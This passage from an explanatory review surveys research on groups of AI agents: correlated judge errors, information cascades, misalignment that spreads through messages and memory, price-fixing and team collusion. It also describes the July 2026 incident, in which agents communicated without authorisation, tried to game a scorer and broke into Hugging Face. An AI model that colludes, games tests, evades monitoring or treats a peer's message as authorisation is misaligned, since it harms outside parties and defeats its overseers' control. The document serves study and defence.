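*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to only 1.98, because the number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers.

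*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

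Questions with more definite answers show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which one was right.

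Asking the same model again adds very little information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.76 to 0.92 between repeated estimates from one small model. At a correlation of 0.9, thirty answers provide about as much information as 1.1 independent answers.

Using models from different families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, any number of judges from one family are worth at most about 1.9 independent judges, compared with 2.9 if every judge comes from a different family. The 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 and outperformed each individual judge, so correlated votes can still be useful.

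This benefit may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

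Shared errors can hurt people whom the models assess. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants would probably rank low under any sensible method. But an applicant whom the models all underrate can't escape the mistake by applying elsewhere.

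Correlated errors also weaken monitoring. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model different from the agents' own, ideally one from another family.

### Following an apparent majority

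Agents that start with independent evidence can also lose that independence by talking. Suppose 25 agents each have a private clue to a yes-or-no question, and each clue has a 60% chance of being right. The agents answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own clue.

If the first two agents both answer yes, the third has two clues for yes and at most one for no. It answers yes whatever its own clue suggests, and so does everyone after it. The growing majority now contains no new information. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the process in effect starts again. The probability that the group settles on the right answer is

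0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%

That is well below the 85% for the independent majority in the earlier example. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even when every agent reasons correctly. Models that follow majorities for no good reason, as De Marzo and colleagues' agents did with meaningless labels, can only make it worse.

Discussion doesn't reliably correct an early mistake either. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single sentence that was misleading even though their source supported it. In a stress test, debate then raised the teams' error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%. Checking the sentence's accuracy might not have prevented this, because the error lay in what the agents inferred from it.

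One remedy is to collect judgements before the agents influence one another. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that review scientific work. Each reviewer would record an assessment before seeing the others', and the reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. In the cascade example, recording all 25 answers first would bring the majority's accuracy back to 85%, but it would make no difference if the agents were 25 copies that shared the same clue. Törnberg bases these principles on research about human institutions. They are still hypotheses, which the paper proposes testing on matched groups of agents.

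### Facts that nobody pools

Independent first votes are the wrong remedy when no agent has enough information to vote well. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of candidate B. If every fact has equal weight, each agent sees a three-to-one case for A, so all four would vote for A in a secret ballot. But together they have four facts for B and three for A, which makes B the better choice.

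Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic tested it by giving groups of four Claude agents such choices about hiring, investment and property. The agents discussed the options and then voted, and a group succeeded if most of its votes went to the option the pooled facts supported. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups based on the other models.

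A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups' difficulty was in exchanging the facts rather than evaluating them. Some groups did worse than if the four agents had tossed coins, which would have given the right option at least three votes about 31% of the time. The facts they had in common led them towards the wrong option, and discussion often failed to correct this.

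For a group to succeed, an agent has to recognise that its private fact matters and mention it. The others then have to let that fact outweigh what they all seem to agree on. Anthropic compares the results with research on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows. People often leave private facts out, or mention them but don't press the point once a consensus has formed.

A better procedure for this task is for every agent to list its facts before any agent names a favourite. The group would then have nearly the same information as the single well-informed agent. But this also gives more influence to any agent that reports something false.

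### Trusting a false report

Anthropic tested this danger with a different task. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts because it could not observe the situation itself. The scouts were scripts, not language models. Each reported on part of the situation, and their areas partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

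The liar could be caught because several scouts reported on the same road. Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on the north road and 45 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 40 for the north road, but the liar reports 70. A listener that averages the three reports gets 50 and wrongly goes north, but if it notices the contradiction, it can discard the false report and go south.

Anthropic compared the models with two policies: trusting every report, and excluding the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. As the lying rate rose, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Newer models generally recovered more of the accuracy that would be lost by trusting every report.

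The scripted scouts made lies easier to detect than they may be elsewhere. Comparing reports cannot expose a liar that reports on something no other agent can see. It also fails when the honest sources share an error. If two scouts ran on the same model and misread the same sign, a third scout that reported it correctly would look like the liar.

### Why scepticism helps in one case and hurts in the other

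In the hidden-profile task, the group needs the report that contradicts the rest. A developer who saw only the false-scout results might train agents to distrust such reports.

Suppose the shared evidence makes option A three times as likely as option B to be the better choice, and then one agent reports a private fact that favours B. An honest agent would make such a report 90% of the time if B is better and 10% of the time if A is better. For a liar, these figures are reversed.

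A listener that is certain the agent is honest should multiply the odds of B by nine. B then becomes 75% likely, so the listener should switch to B. If the listener thinks the agent is only 70% likely to be honest, B is about 39% likely and the listener should stay with A. The listener should switch only if it thinks the agent is more than about 81% likely to be honest.

A listener should trust the agents in the hidden-profile task, who are all honest, more than a scout that lies half the time. An agent with one fixed level of trust will therefore either follow the liar or ignore the honest agents. Anthropic makes the same point by comparing agents with human institutions, in which trust depends on the situation. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain, but they also protect a lone witness.

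Records of who said what would let agents adjust their trust in a similar way. A listener could check a scout's past reports against what later turned out to be true. It could also see when three agents are repeating one scout's claim, which should count as a single report. Törnberg adds that agents can be copied or replaced, so a bad reputation attached to one agent may be easy to shed. Records should therefore also identify the model and the person or organisation that operates it.

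### Copying a peer's excuse

Agents can also influence one another's judgement of what is permissible. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one OpenAI agent cited "peers doing it" in its written reasoning as grounds to continue. This resembles the information cascade, except that the agent treated its peers' behaviour as evidence about how to act rather than about facts.

Anderson cautions that it isn't clear how strong this influence was. The agents probably found the others' messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have given them an excuse for something they would have done anyway. To find out whether groups behave worse than single agents, researchers have to give both the same task.

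*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 business tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a problem that had gotten a real company into trouble with a US regulator. For example, one task was to raise a bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender for a site where misinformation attracted more views, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

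Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A model judge scored the consultancy's proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. They refused more often, and refusals earned a perfect ethics score, which explains part of the gap. Excluding refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters also found the single agents' proposals more ethical, rating them 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the groups' proposals.

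The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent that had to produce only financial projections rarely considered whom the plan would harm. When agents with broader roles did raise concerns, other agents ignored the concerns and dropped them from later emails. In the software team, reviewers tended to defer. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible, and the reviewing agent approved it without objecting, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues also found that adding more review did not close the gap.

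Better training for individual agents closed much of the gap between groups' ethics scores and the higher scores of single agents. The researchers repeated the tests with the newer Opus 4.5 and measured this gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

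In the news task, single agents and groups improved by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap between them remained. Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had no consistent one. Groups are therefore not always less ethical than their members, and the training of individual agents sometimes carries over to groups, but a developer can't tell whether it has without testing the group.

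*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made this worse. Reinforcing the model's existing traits worked better.

### Safety instructions that backfire

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports that more safety instructions can make some groups of agents behave worse, and calls this effect "alignment backfire". Ten agents played residents of a closed facility where an authority figure introduced sexual coercion, punished those who resisted and finally ordered silence. Some or all of the agents were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran 150 simulations, half in English and half in Japanese, and scored each group on an index of "collective pathology",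 where higher scores are worse.

| Agents with the safety instruction | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| All | −1.22 | 1.00 |

The instruction helped English-speaking groups but seemed to harm Japanese-speaking ones. Fukui attributes this to differences in how the agents protected one another. In Japanese, about 89% of protective remarks appealed to group harmony, such as by urging everyone to support each other. These appeals don't challenge the person causing harm. In English, 41% of protective remarks were of this kind, and agents more often defended a particular person or proposed changing the rules.

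However, the index is a questionable measure of harm. It counts keywords, adding points for private thoughts and sexual content and subtracting them for protective language, so an agent that names a sexual act to condemn it can make its group look worse. The refusal rates also conflict with the index. When the authority figure ordered silence, 74% of Japanese-speaking agents refused if all had the safety instruction, compared with 52% if none did. Fukui counters that these refusals were mostly collective appeals that did not address a specific wrong.

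The experiment also tested prompts rather than training, so the results don't show that training a model to be safer makes groups of its copies worse. The safety instruction was a paragraph of about 200 tokens, written in English even for the Japanese-speaking groups. This first study was exploratory and confirmed none of the four hypotheses from Fukui's pilot.

Three later studies, which Fukui registered in advance, give mixed support. The instruction had the intended effect in eight of 16 languages and no effect or a harmful one in the other eight. The benefit in English appeared in all three model families tested, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model. When Fukui told agents to think as individuals, those agents became the main source of the problem. The measure is weak, but the studies give developers a reason to test safety prompts on whole groups of agents and in the languages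 their users speak.

### Ideas that spread through messages

In these experiments, influence stayed within one conversation or project. An idea could reach many more agents if each agent that adopted it passed it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that spread this way through ordinary messages.

In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them had instructions to promote a belief. In the other, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. If each meeting passes an idea on with probability *p*, the idea tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/*p* others, which is more than five when *p* is 20%.

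Harmless causes, such as protecting whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief that AI systems should dominate people took hold in groups of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents, but not among GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The ideas often changed over many meetings as agents retold them in their own words. For example, a call for AI rights became a vaguer promise to treat other minds as real.

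A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Many warned agents also persuaded their conversation partner to drop the idea. Agents with a task spread ideas less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass them on. The researchers found no sign that ideas had spread very successfully on Moltbook, the social platform for agents. They conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited", and Anderson describes it as currently easy to mitigate.

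Ideas that reach an agent through stored memory are harder to stop. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that wrote misaligned goals into their memory, where later agents inherited them. These goals survived 100 unrelated sessions and passed to more capable models. Having another model audit the memory reduced the rate of spread from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory still left it at 11%, because the agents could also leave information in files. Warning an agent about other agents' messages may not protect it from notes that appear to be its own.

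How far an agent's output spreads also depends on its position in the network. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traced how harmful content passed between agents through shared material. Of 318 affected agents, 53% passed it to nobody, while the 20% that spread it most accounted for 69% of the transmissions. The biggest spreaders were the agents whose work the others read most. Similarly, *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that false statements from well-connected agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge often stayed there. An operator that can't check every message can therefore prevent a large share of the spread by checking those from the most widely read agents.

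### Traits hidden in ordinary text

Checking messages relies on the reader recognising harmful ones. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller et al., 2026) tested whether an agent can pass on a bias without mentioning it. Some models associate unrelated things. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, is more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal if it prefers the number 613. The researchers told the first of six agents to favour a number associated with an animal, and each agent then talked to the next in a chain. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

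Every agent became more likely to name the lion, though the effect generally weakened along the chain. Talking about any number changed the agents' answers, so the fairest comparison is with conversations about random numbers. On average, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often when the numbers were linked to it as when they were random, and the sixth agent named it twice as often.

The effect on honesty was much smaller. Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers linked to truthful answers with numbers linked to common misconceptions, using a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. The average gap was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. Having a conversation about either kind of number lowered scores more, from 78.7% for the model with a neutral prompt to about 74% for the third agent.

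These associations differ between models, so a number that one model links to lions may mean nothing to another. Using different model families in a chain should interrupt this kind of transfer, but it would not stop a persuasive argument that any model can read.

Developers could also spread traits by training one model on text that another has generated. Earlier research found that a model trained on apparently meaningless data from a biased model can acquire that model's bias, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The bias transferred only within a certain range of training settings, and it generally disappeared if the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training.

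## When does cooperation among agents work against people?

Agents can cooperate successfully and still harm people outside the group, like the petrol stations in the first section. To end a dispute, agents have to work out what the others want, make promises the others believe, and notice when somebody breaks one. A cartel, a group of sellers that keeps prices high, needs the same skills.

The mathematics is the same too. Suppose several sellers pay 10 for an item and customers will pay up to 15. Customers buy 120 items each round from whoever is cheapest, and sellers with equal prices split the sales. If *n* sellers all charge 15, they share a profit of 600. A seller that charges a penny less takes nearly the whole 600 once, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, nobody earns anything afterwards. If the chance of another round is *δ*, keeping the price high pays when

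(600/*n*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 600

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. For two sellers the threshold is 1/2, exactly as it was for two agents sharing a server. Anything that makes future dealings more likely therefore helps both pairs cooperate. But the agents on the server gain by wasting less, while the sellers' 600 comes from their customers.

### Fixing prices with and without a private channel

Anthropic tested a market of this kind with three to eight agents, each paying the same wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

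Anthropic then removed every direct communication channel between the agents. They could still see a public board of listings, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. A public price list can support a cartel without any conversation. A seller can show that it is willing to charge more by raising its listed price, and the others can see at once if anyone undercuts them. If the others always match a price cut immediately, a seller gains nothing by making one.

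Equal prices don't prove collusion, because competition would also push sellers with equal costs to the same price, just above 10. The size of the margin would distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't give it for the runs without a channel. The explicit agreements are stronger evidence of collusion.

Training each agent to serve its principal would not prevent high prices, because the principals are sellers who benefit from them. Customers need separate protection, through a law, a rule in the agents' instructions or a monitor. Competition law mostly targets agreements, but agents that only watch one another's prices may never make an agreement.

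Similarity between agents doesn't always benefit the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which badly reduced their own rewards.

### Collusion inside a team

Agents that are supposed to share a goal can also collude. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which some members might secretly favour one another. In one simulated workplace, agents on a software team each choose a job. The team scores points for finishing important jobs and loses points when two agents pick the same job or an agent is badly suited to its job.

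Because the researchers wrote the scoring rule, they could measure collusion by its cost. If *F* is the team's score, *x*\* is the set of choices the team makes in normal operation and *x* is the set it makes when some members collude, the damage is

Δ = *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

This catches only collusion that hurts the whole team. To see whether a pair gained at the others' expense, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while everyone else's stayed the same. If the pair's average regret is 1 and the other agents' is 4, the pair has an advantage of 3. A language model also read the agents' messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. Its ratings agreed with the consensus of three human raters about as well as an individual rater's did.

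In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel in addition to the team's public one. Some pairs had only the normal instructions, while others were told to maximise their joint reward. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed in each way, compared with teams that had no private channel.

| | Normal instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
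| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues' statistics are too weak to support their conclusion that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, even if nobody asks them to. With the channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but random variation alone would raise it in about half. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. A follow-up with more runs did find a real advantage for GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers chose that model because it had already shown a large effect.

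The collusion rating rose more reliably, by 0.51 points on average. But some of what the researchers label unprompted collusion looks like good teamwork. In their example, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel for planning.

Agents that were told to collude often did it badly. In one pattern, called "collusion on paper", agents plan to favour each other and then choose actions that don't. Pairs based on the open model Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage even when they chose first, although better options were available. Instructions that encouraged deception worked less well than a plain request to maximise the pair's reward.

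In a simulated hospital network, colluding agents also achieved their aims more reliably if one of them controlled the shared supplies. Some of these groups did well for themselves while the network's total score stayed near normal, so a manager watching only the total would have missed them. Reading the private messages worked better. In software teams, the average advantage of pairs told to collude fell from 3.8 to 0.4 when a monitor posted any suspicious exchange on the team's public board.

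### The July 2026 incident

Real agents have colluded on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In roughly five days they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

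Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

The agents cooperated impressively by the standards of the earlier experiments. They divided up the work, shared tools and developed signals for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, the kind of sacrifice that players in a public goods game usually fail to make. As Törnberg points out, coordination made the agents more capable and led them to shared objectives outside their assigned tasks. This was collusion in both senses,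 because it harmed an outside company and defeated OpenAI's intentions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents refused to join because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused over the same concern but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation even though no person had given any.

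OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The company ran the test without the monitoring and other safeguards it uses elsewhere. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. The incident is therefore better evidence of what capable agents can do without safeguards than of how often they collude in ordinary use.

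How the behaviour arose in training is still uncertain. OpenAI attributes it to the training for group work described earlier, and reports that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. That increase fits OpenAI's explanation, but it would also have occurred if the agents had simply learned that sharing answers earned rewards.

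Outside researchers have not settled this. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, which was outside their agreed scope. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes.

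It is also unclear what goals such groups will pursue. Anderson expects them to be more ambitious than those of typical single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help. The July agents did seek help when they got stuck, which fits this argument, but their goal remained the modest one of passing a test.

Agents can also contribute to harm without planning anything together. Anderson describes an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Monitoring each agent separately is a poor defence because the harm is visible only when someone looks at the tasks together.

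### Keeping agents in competition

If cooperation among agents is dangerous, developers could instead make agents compete for people's approval. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an early version, AI safety via debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one.

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study competition in a market of AI advisers, none of which has to be aligned with its user. In one example, a doctor's AI advisers come from drug companies. Each adviser's goals include both patients' recovery and sales of its own company's drug.

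Suppose drugs A and B are each the better choice for half the patients. The doctor can't tell which drug is better for a given patient, but the advisers can. The right drug is worth 6 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each adviser values the patient's health as much as the doctor does, but also gains 2 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug and loses 2 if the doctor prescribes the other.

| Better drug | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Adviser A | Adviser B |
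|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| A | B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | A | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | B | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Adviser A always prefers drug A, even for patients who need B, and adviser B always prefers drug B. If each recommends its own drug every time, the doctor learns nothing from consulting one or both of them and averages 5, the same as by guessing.

Now suppose the doctor compares the two advisers' results over many patients and keeps the better adviser. At first the advisers are equally useless, so the doctor picks adviser A and prescribes drug A. Adviser A averages 7 and adviser B averages 3. If adviser B began giving honest advice, the doctor would average 6 by following it and would switch to adviser B, whose own average would double to 6.

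Competition makes honesty worthwhile even for two advisers that would both rather mislead, so the doctor averages at least 6 in every equilibrium. In every row of the table, the doctor's payoff is the average of the two advisers' payoffs. If the doctor averaged less than 6, at least one adviser would too, and that adviser could get 6 by offering honest advice and winning the doctor over.

### How closely must the advisers' interests match the user's?

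The two biases in the example cancel exactly, but the general result allows for some error. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* in situation *y*, and *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) the payoff to adviser *i*, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Collina and colleagues require a set of weights *wᵢ*, none negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

|Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

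for every action and situation. In other words, some weighted mix of the advisers' interests, shifted up or down if necessary, never differs from the user's by more than *ε*. Mathematicians call the set of all such mixes the convex hull. The user's interests can lie in or near it even if they are far from every single adviser's.

If the user picks the best adviser after comparing them, then in every Nash equilibrium the user gets at least

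*U*\* − 2*ε*

where *U*\* is what a perfectly aligned adviser could provide. The proof follows the doctor's case, with the weighted mix in place of the simple average. The factor of 2 appears because the mix may be wrong by *ε* about the equilibrium and by another *ε* about the honest alternative. Nobody has to know the weights. The same limit holds for a user who consults all the advisers, provided that a perfectly aligned adviser could show that user the best action.

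Opposing commercial interests can meet the condition. So can developers who try to serve the user's interests but make random errors that cancel out, though this may take many models. With ten possible actions, ten situations and *ε* = 0.1, under the paper's formula a plain average needs 415 independent advisers to be close enough with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough with better weights, but adding more models doesn't cancel the correlated errors described earlier.

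### Evidence for the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models match people's judgements better than single models do. In one test, they simulated the user's ratings of 1,000 moral scenarios by instructing GPT-4.1-mini to act as an ordinary person. The advisers were the same model rating the scenarios under 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single adviser. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. The weights mattered, since a plain average of the advisers did worse on films than the best single adviser.

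They also used real survey answers from Americans on subjects such as race, gender and climate. Weighted combinations of up to nine language models matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error. The theorem needs a small error in every case, and a mix could match someone on nearly every question and still be badly wrong about the most important one. The advisers in the first two tests were also variations on a single model, not products of companies with different aims.

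The researchers then calculated equilibria for small markets of up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second adviser greatly improved the user's outcome. These results confirm that the mathematics works in small examples, but they don't test language models competing for a user.

### How collusion and shared bias break the result

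Two advisers in a Nash equilibrium may still be able to gain by changing their strategies together. In the doctor's case, this makes no difference because the advisers' combined payoff is always twice the doctor's, so any scheme that hurts the doctor also lowers their combined payoff.

Collusion becomes profitable when one company has much more at stake than the other. Suppose adviser A gains or loses 8 points depending on the drug, while adviser B still gains or loses 2. One-fifth of A's payoff plus four-fifths of B's equals the doctor's payoff exactly, so the theorem still guarantees the doctor 6 if the advisers act separately. But if both recommend drug A to everyone, A averages 13 and B averages 3, for a total of 16, compared with 12 under honest advice. Company A can then pay company B 5, which leaves each with 8 instead of 6, while the doctor's average drops to 5. Company B could get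 at most 7 by breaking the deal. A binding contract helped the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it would enforce bad medical advice here.

Shared bias does the same damage without any agreement between the advisers. Suppose instead that both companies gain 3 whenever the doctor prescribes either drug. Half the patients need a drug and half would do better without one. As before, the right choice is worth 6 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. If both advisers recommend a drug to everyone, each averages 8 and the doctor averages 5. An adviser that switched to honest advice would win the doctor's business but average only 7.5, so neither has a reason to switch.

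No mix of the two advisers can remove a bias they share. Here *ε* is 1.5 on the doctor's scale, so the theorem permits a loss of up to 3 points, and the doctor loses 1. Adding an insurer whose adviser is equally biased against prescribing would help, because its bias would cancel theirs, but adding a third drug company would not. A regulator relying on competition should therefore care more about whether advisers' interests differ than about how many advisers there are.

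The theorem also assumes that advisers commit to a fixed way of answering, much as a company releases a finished model. Collina and colleagues note that this assumption may fit less well as agents start to remember and adapt. Advisers that adapt to one another over many rounds can also collude more easily, like the sellers who watched the public price board.

Finally, users have to recognise which adviser serves them best. If a doctor can't tell good advice from bad, neither adviser has a reason to become honest. But in Anthropic's Project Deal market, people whose agents used the weaker model got worse prices and still rated their deals just as fair.

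## What happens when rules are placed between agents?

When users can't tell which agent serves them well, someone else can check agents' actions where they affect other agents. A marketplace might refuse a bid, fine a seller or suspend an agent, whatever model the agent runs on. Such rules combine the two approaches because they limit what each agent may do and can also change how it should respond to the others. Agents can't opt out of these rules and stay in the market, whereas the agents in *CoopEval* could vote down a contract or decline to use a mediator.

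### Subtracting a sanction

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe an institution as a change to the agents' payoffs:

*uᵢ*ᴵ(*a*) = *uᵢ*(*a*) − *Sᵢ*(*a*)

Here *a* lists what every agent does, *uᵢ*(*a*) is agent *i*'s ordinary payoff, and *Sᵢ*(*a*) is the sanction it receives. If the sanction for breaking a rule is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking it alone, then everyone following the rule is a Nash equilibrium.

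In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so a sanction *S* has to exceed 1 to deter it. Real institutions miss some violations. If an institution catches a share *p* of them, the expected sanction *pS* has to exceed 1. With a fine of 2 and a 60% chance of detection, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 on average, less than the 2 from cooperating. With a 40% chance, it yields 2.2, so the agent defects.

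False accusations weaken deterrence too, because they make good behaviour less rewarding. If the institution also fines innocent agents with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* > 1. With *p* at 60% and *q* at 20%, a fine of 2 no longer deters. A fine of 3 would be enough, but an innocent agent would then lose 0.6 per round on average.

An institution that applies sanctions has to notice violations, judge the evidence and impose penalties. Pierucci and colleagues propose putting the rules in a public file that agents and auditors can read. One program, the Oracle, would compare agents' public actions with the rules, and another, the Controller, would apply the penalties. Each agent would have a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the file would specify what moves an agent from one standing to another, including back to active. A system with only two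 standings, active and suspended, is easy to understand, but it punishes a small pricing oddity as severely as a long-running cartel.

The penalty distinguishes this approach from written principles. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, a ban on dividing up a market is a norm, which works only if the agent is disposed to comply. Adding a fine for violations turns it into a rule.

Another argument for rules is that they are easier to check than agents as groups grow. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together even if each agent is safe alone. On this view, developers would have to examine every pair but check the rules only once. This underestimates the work of checking rules, because whether a sanction is large enough depends on what agents can gain, and new agents may find violations that are more profitable or that the Oracle can't detect.

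### Fines compared with instructions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested such rules in a simulated market. Two firms each chose how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents running the firms had instructions to maximise profit and couldn't message each other. They could still collude by dividing the market so that each firm made a different product. This has the same effect as the price-matching described earlier, since each product then has only one main seller.

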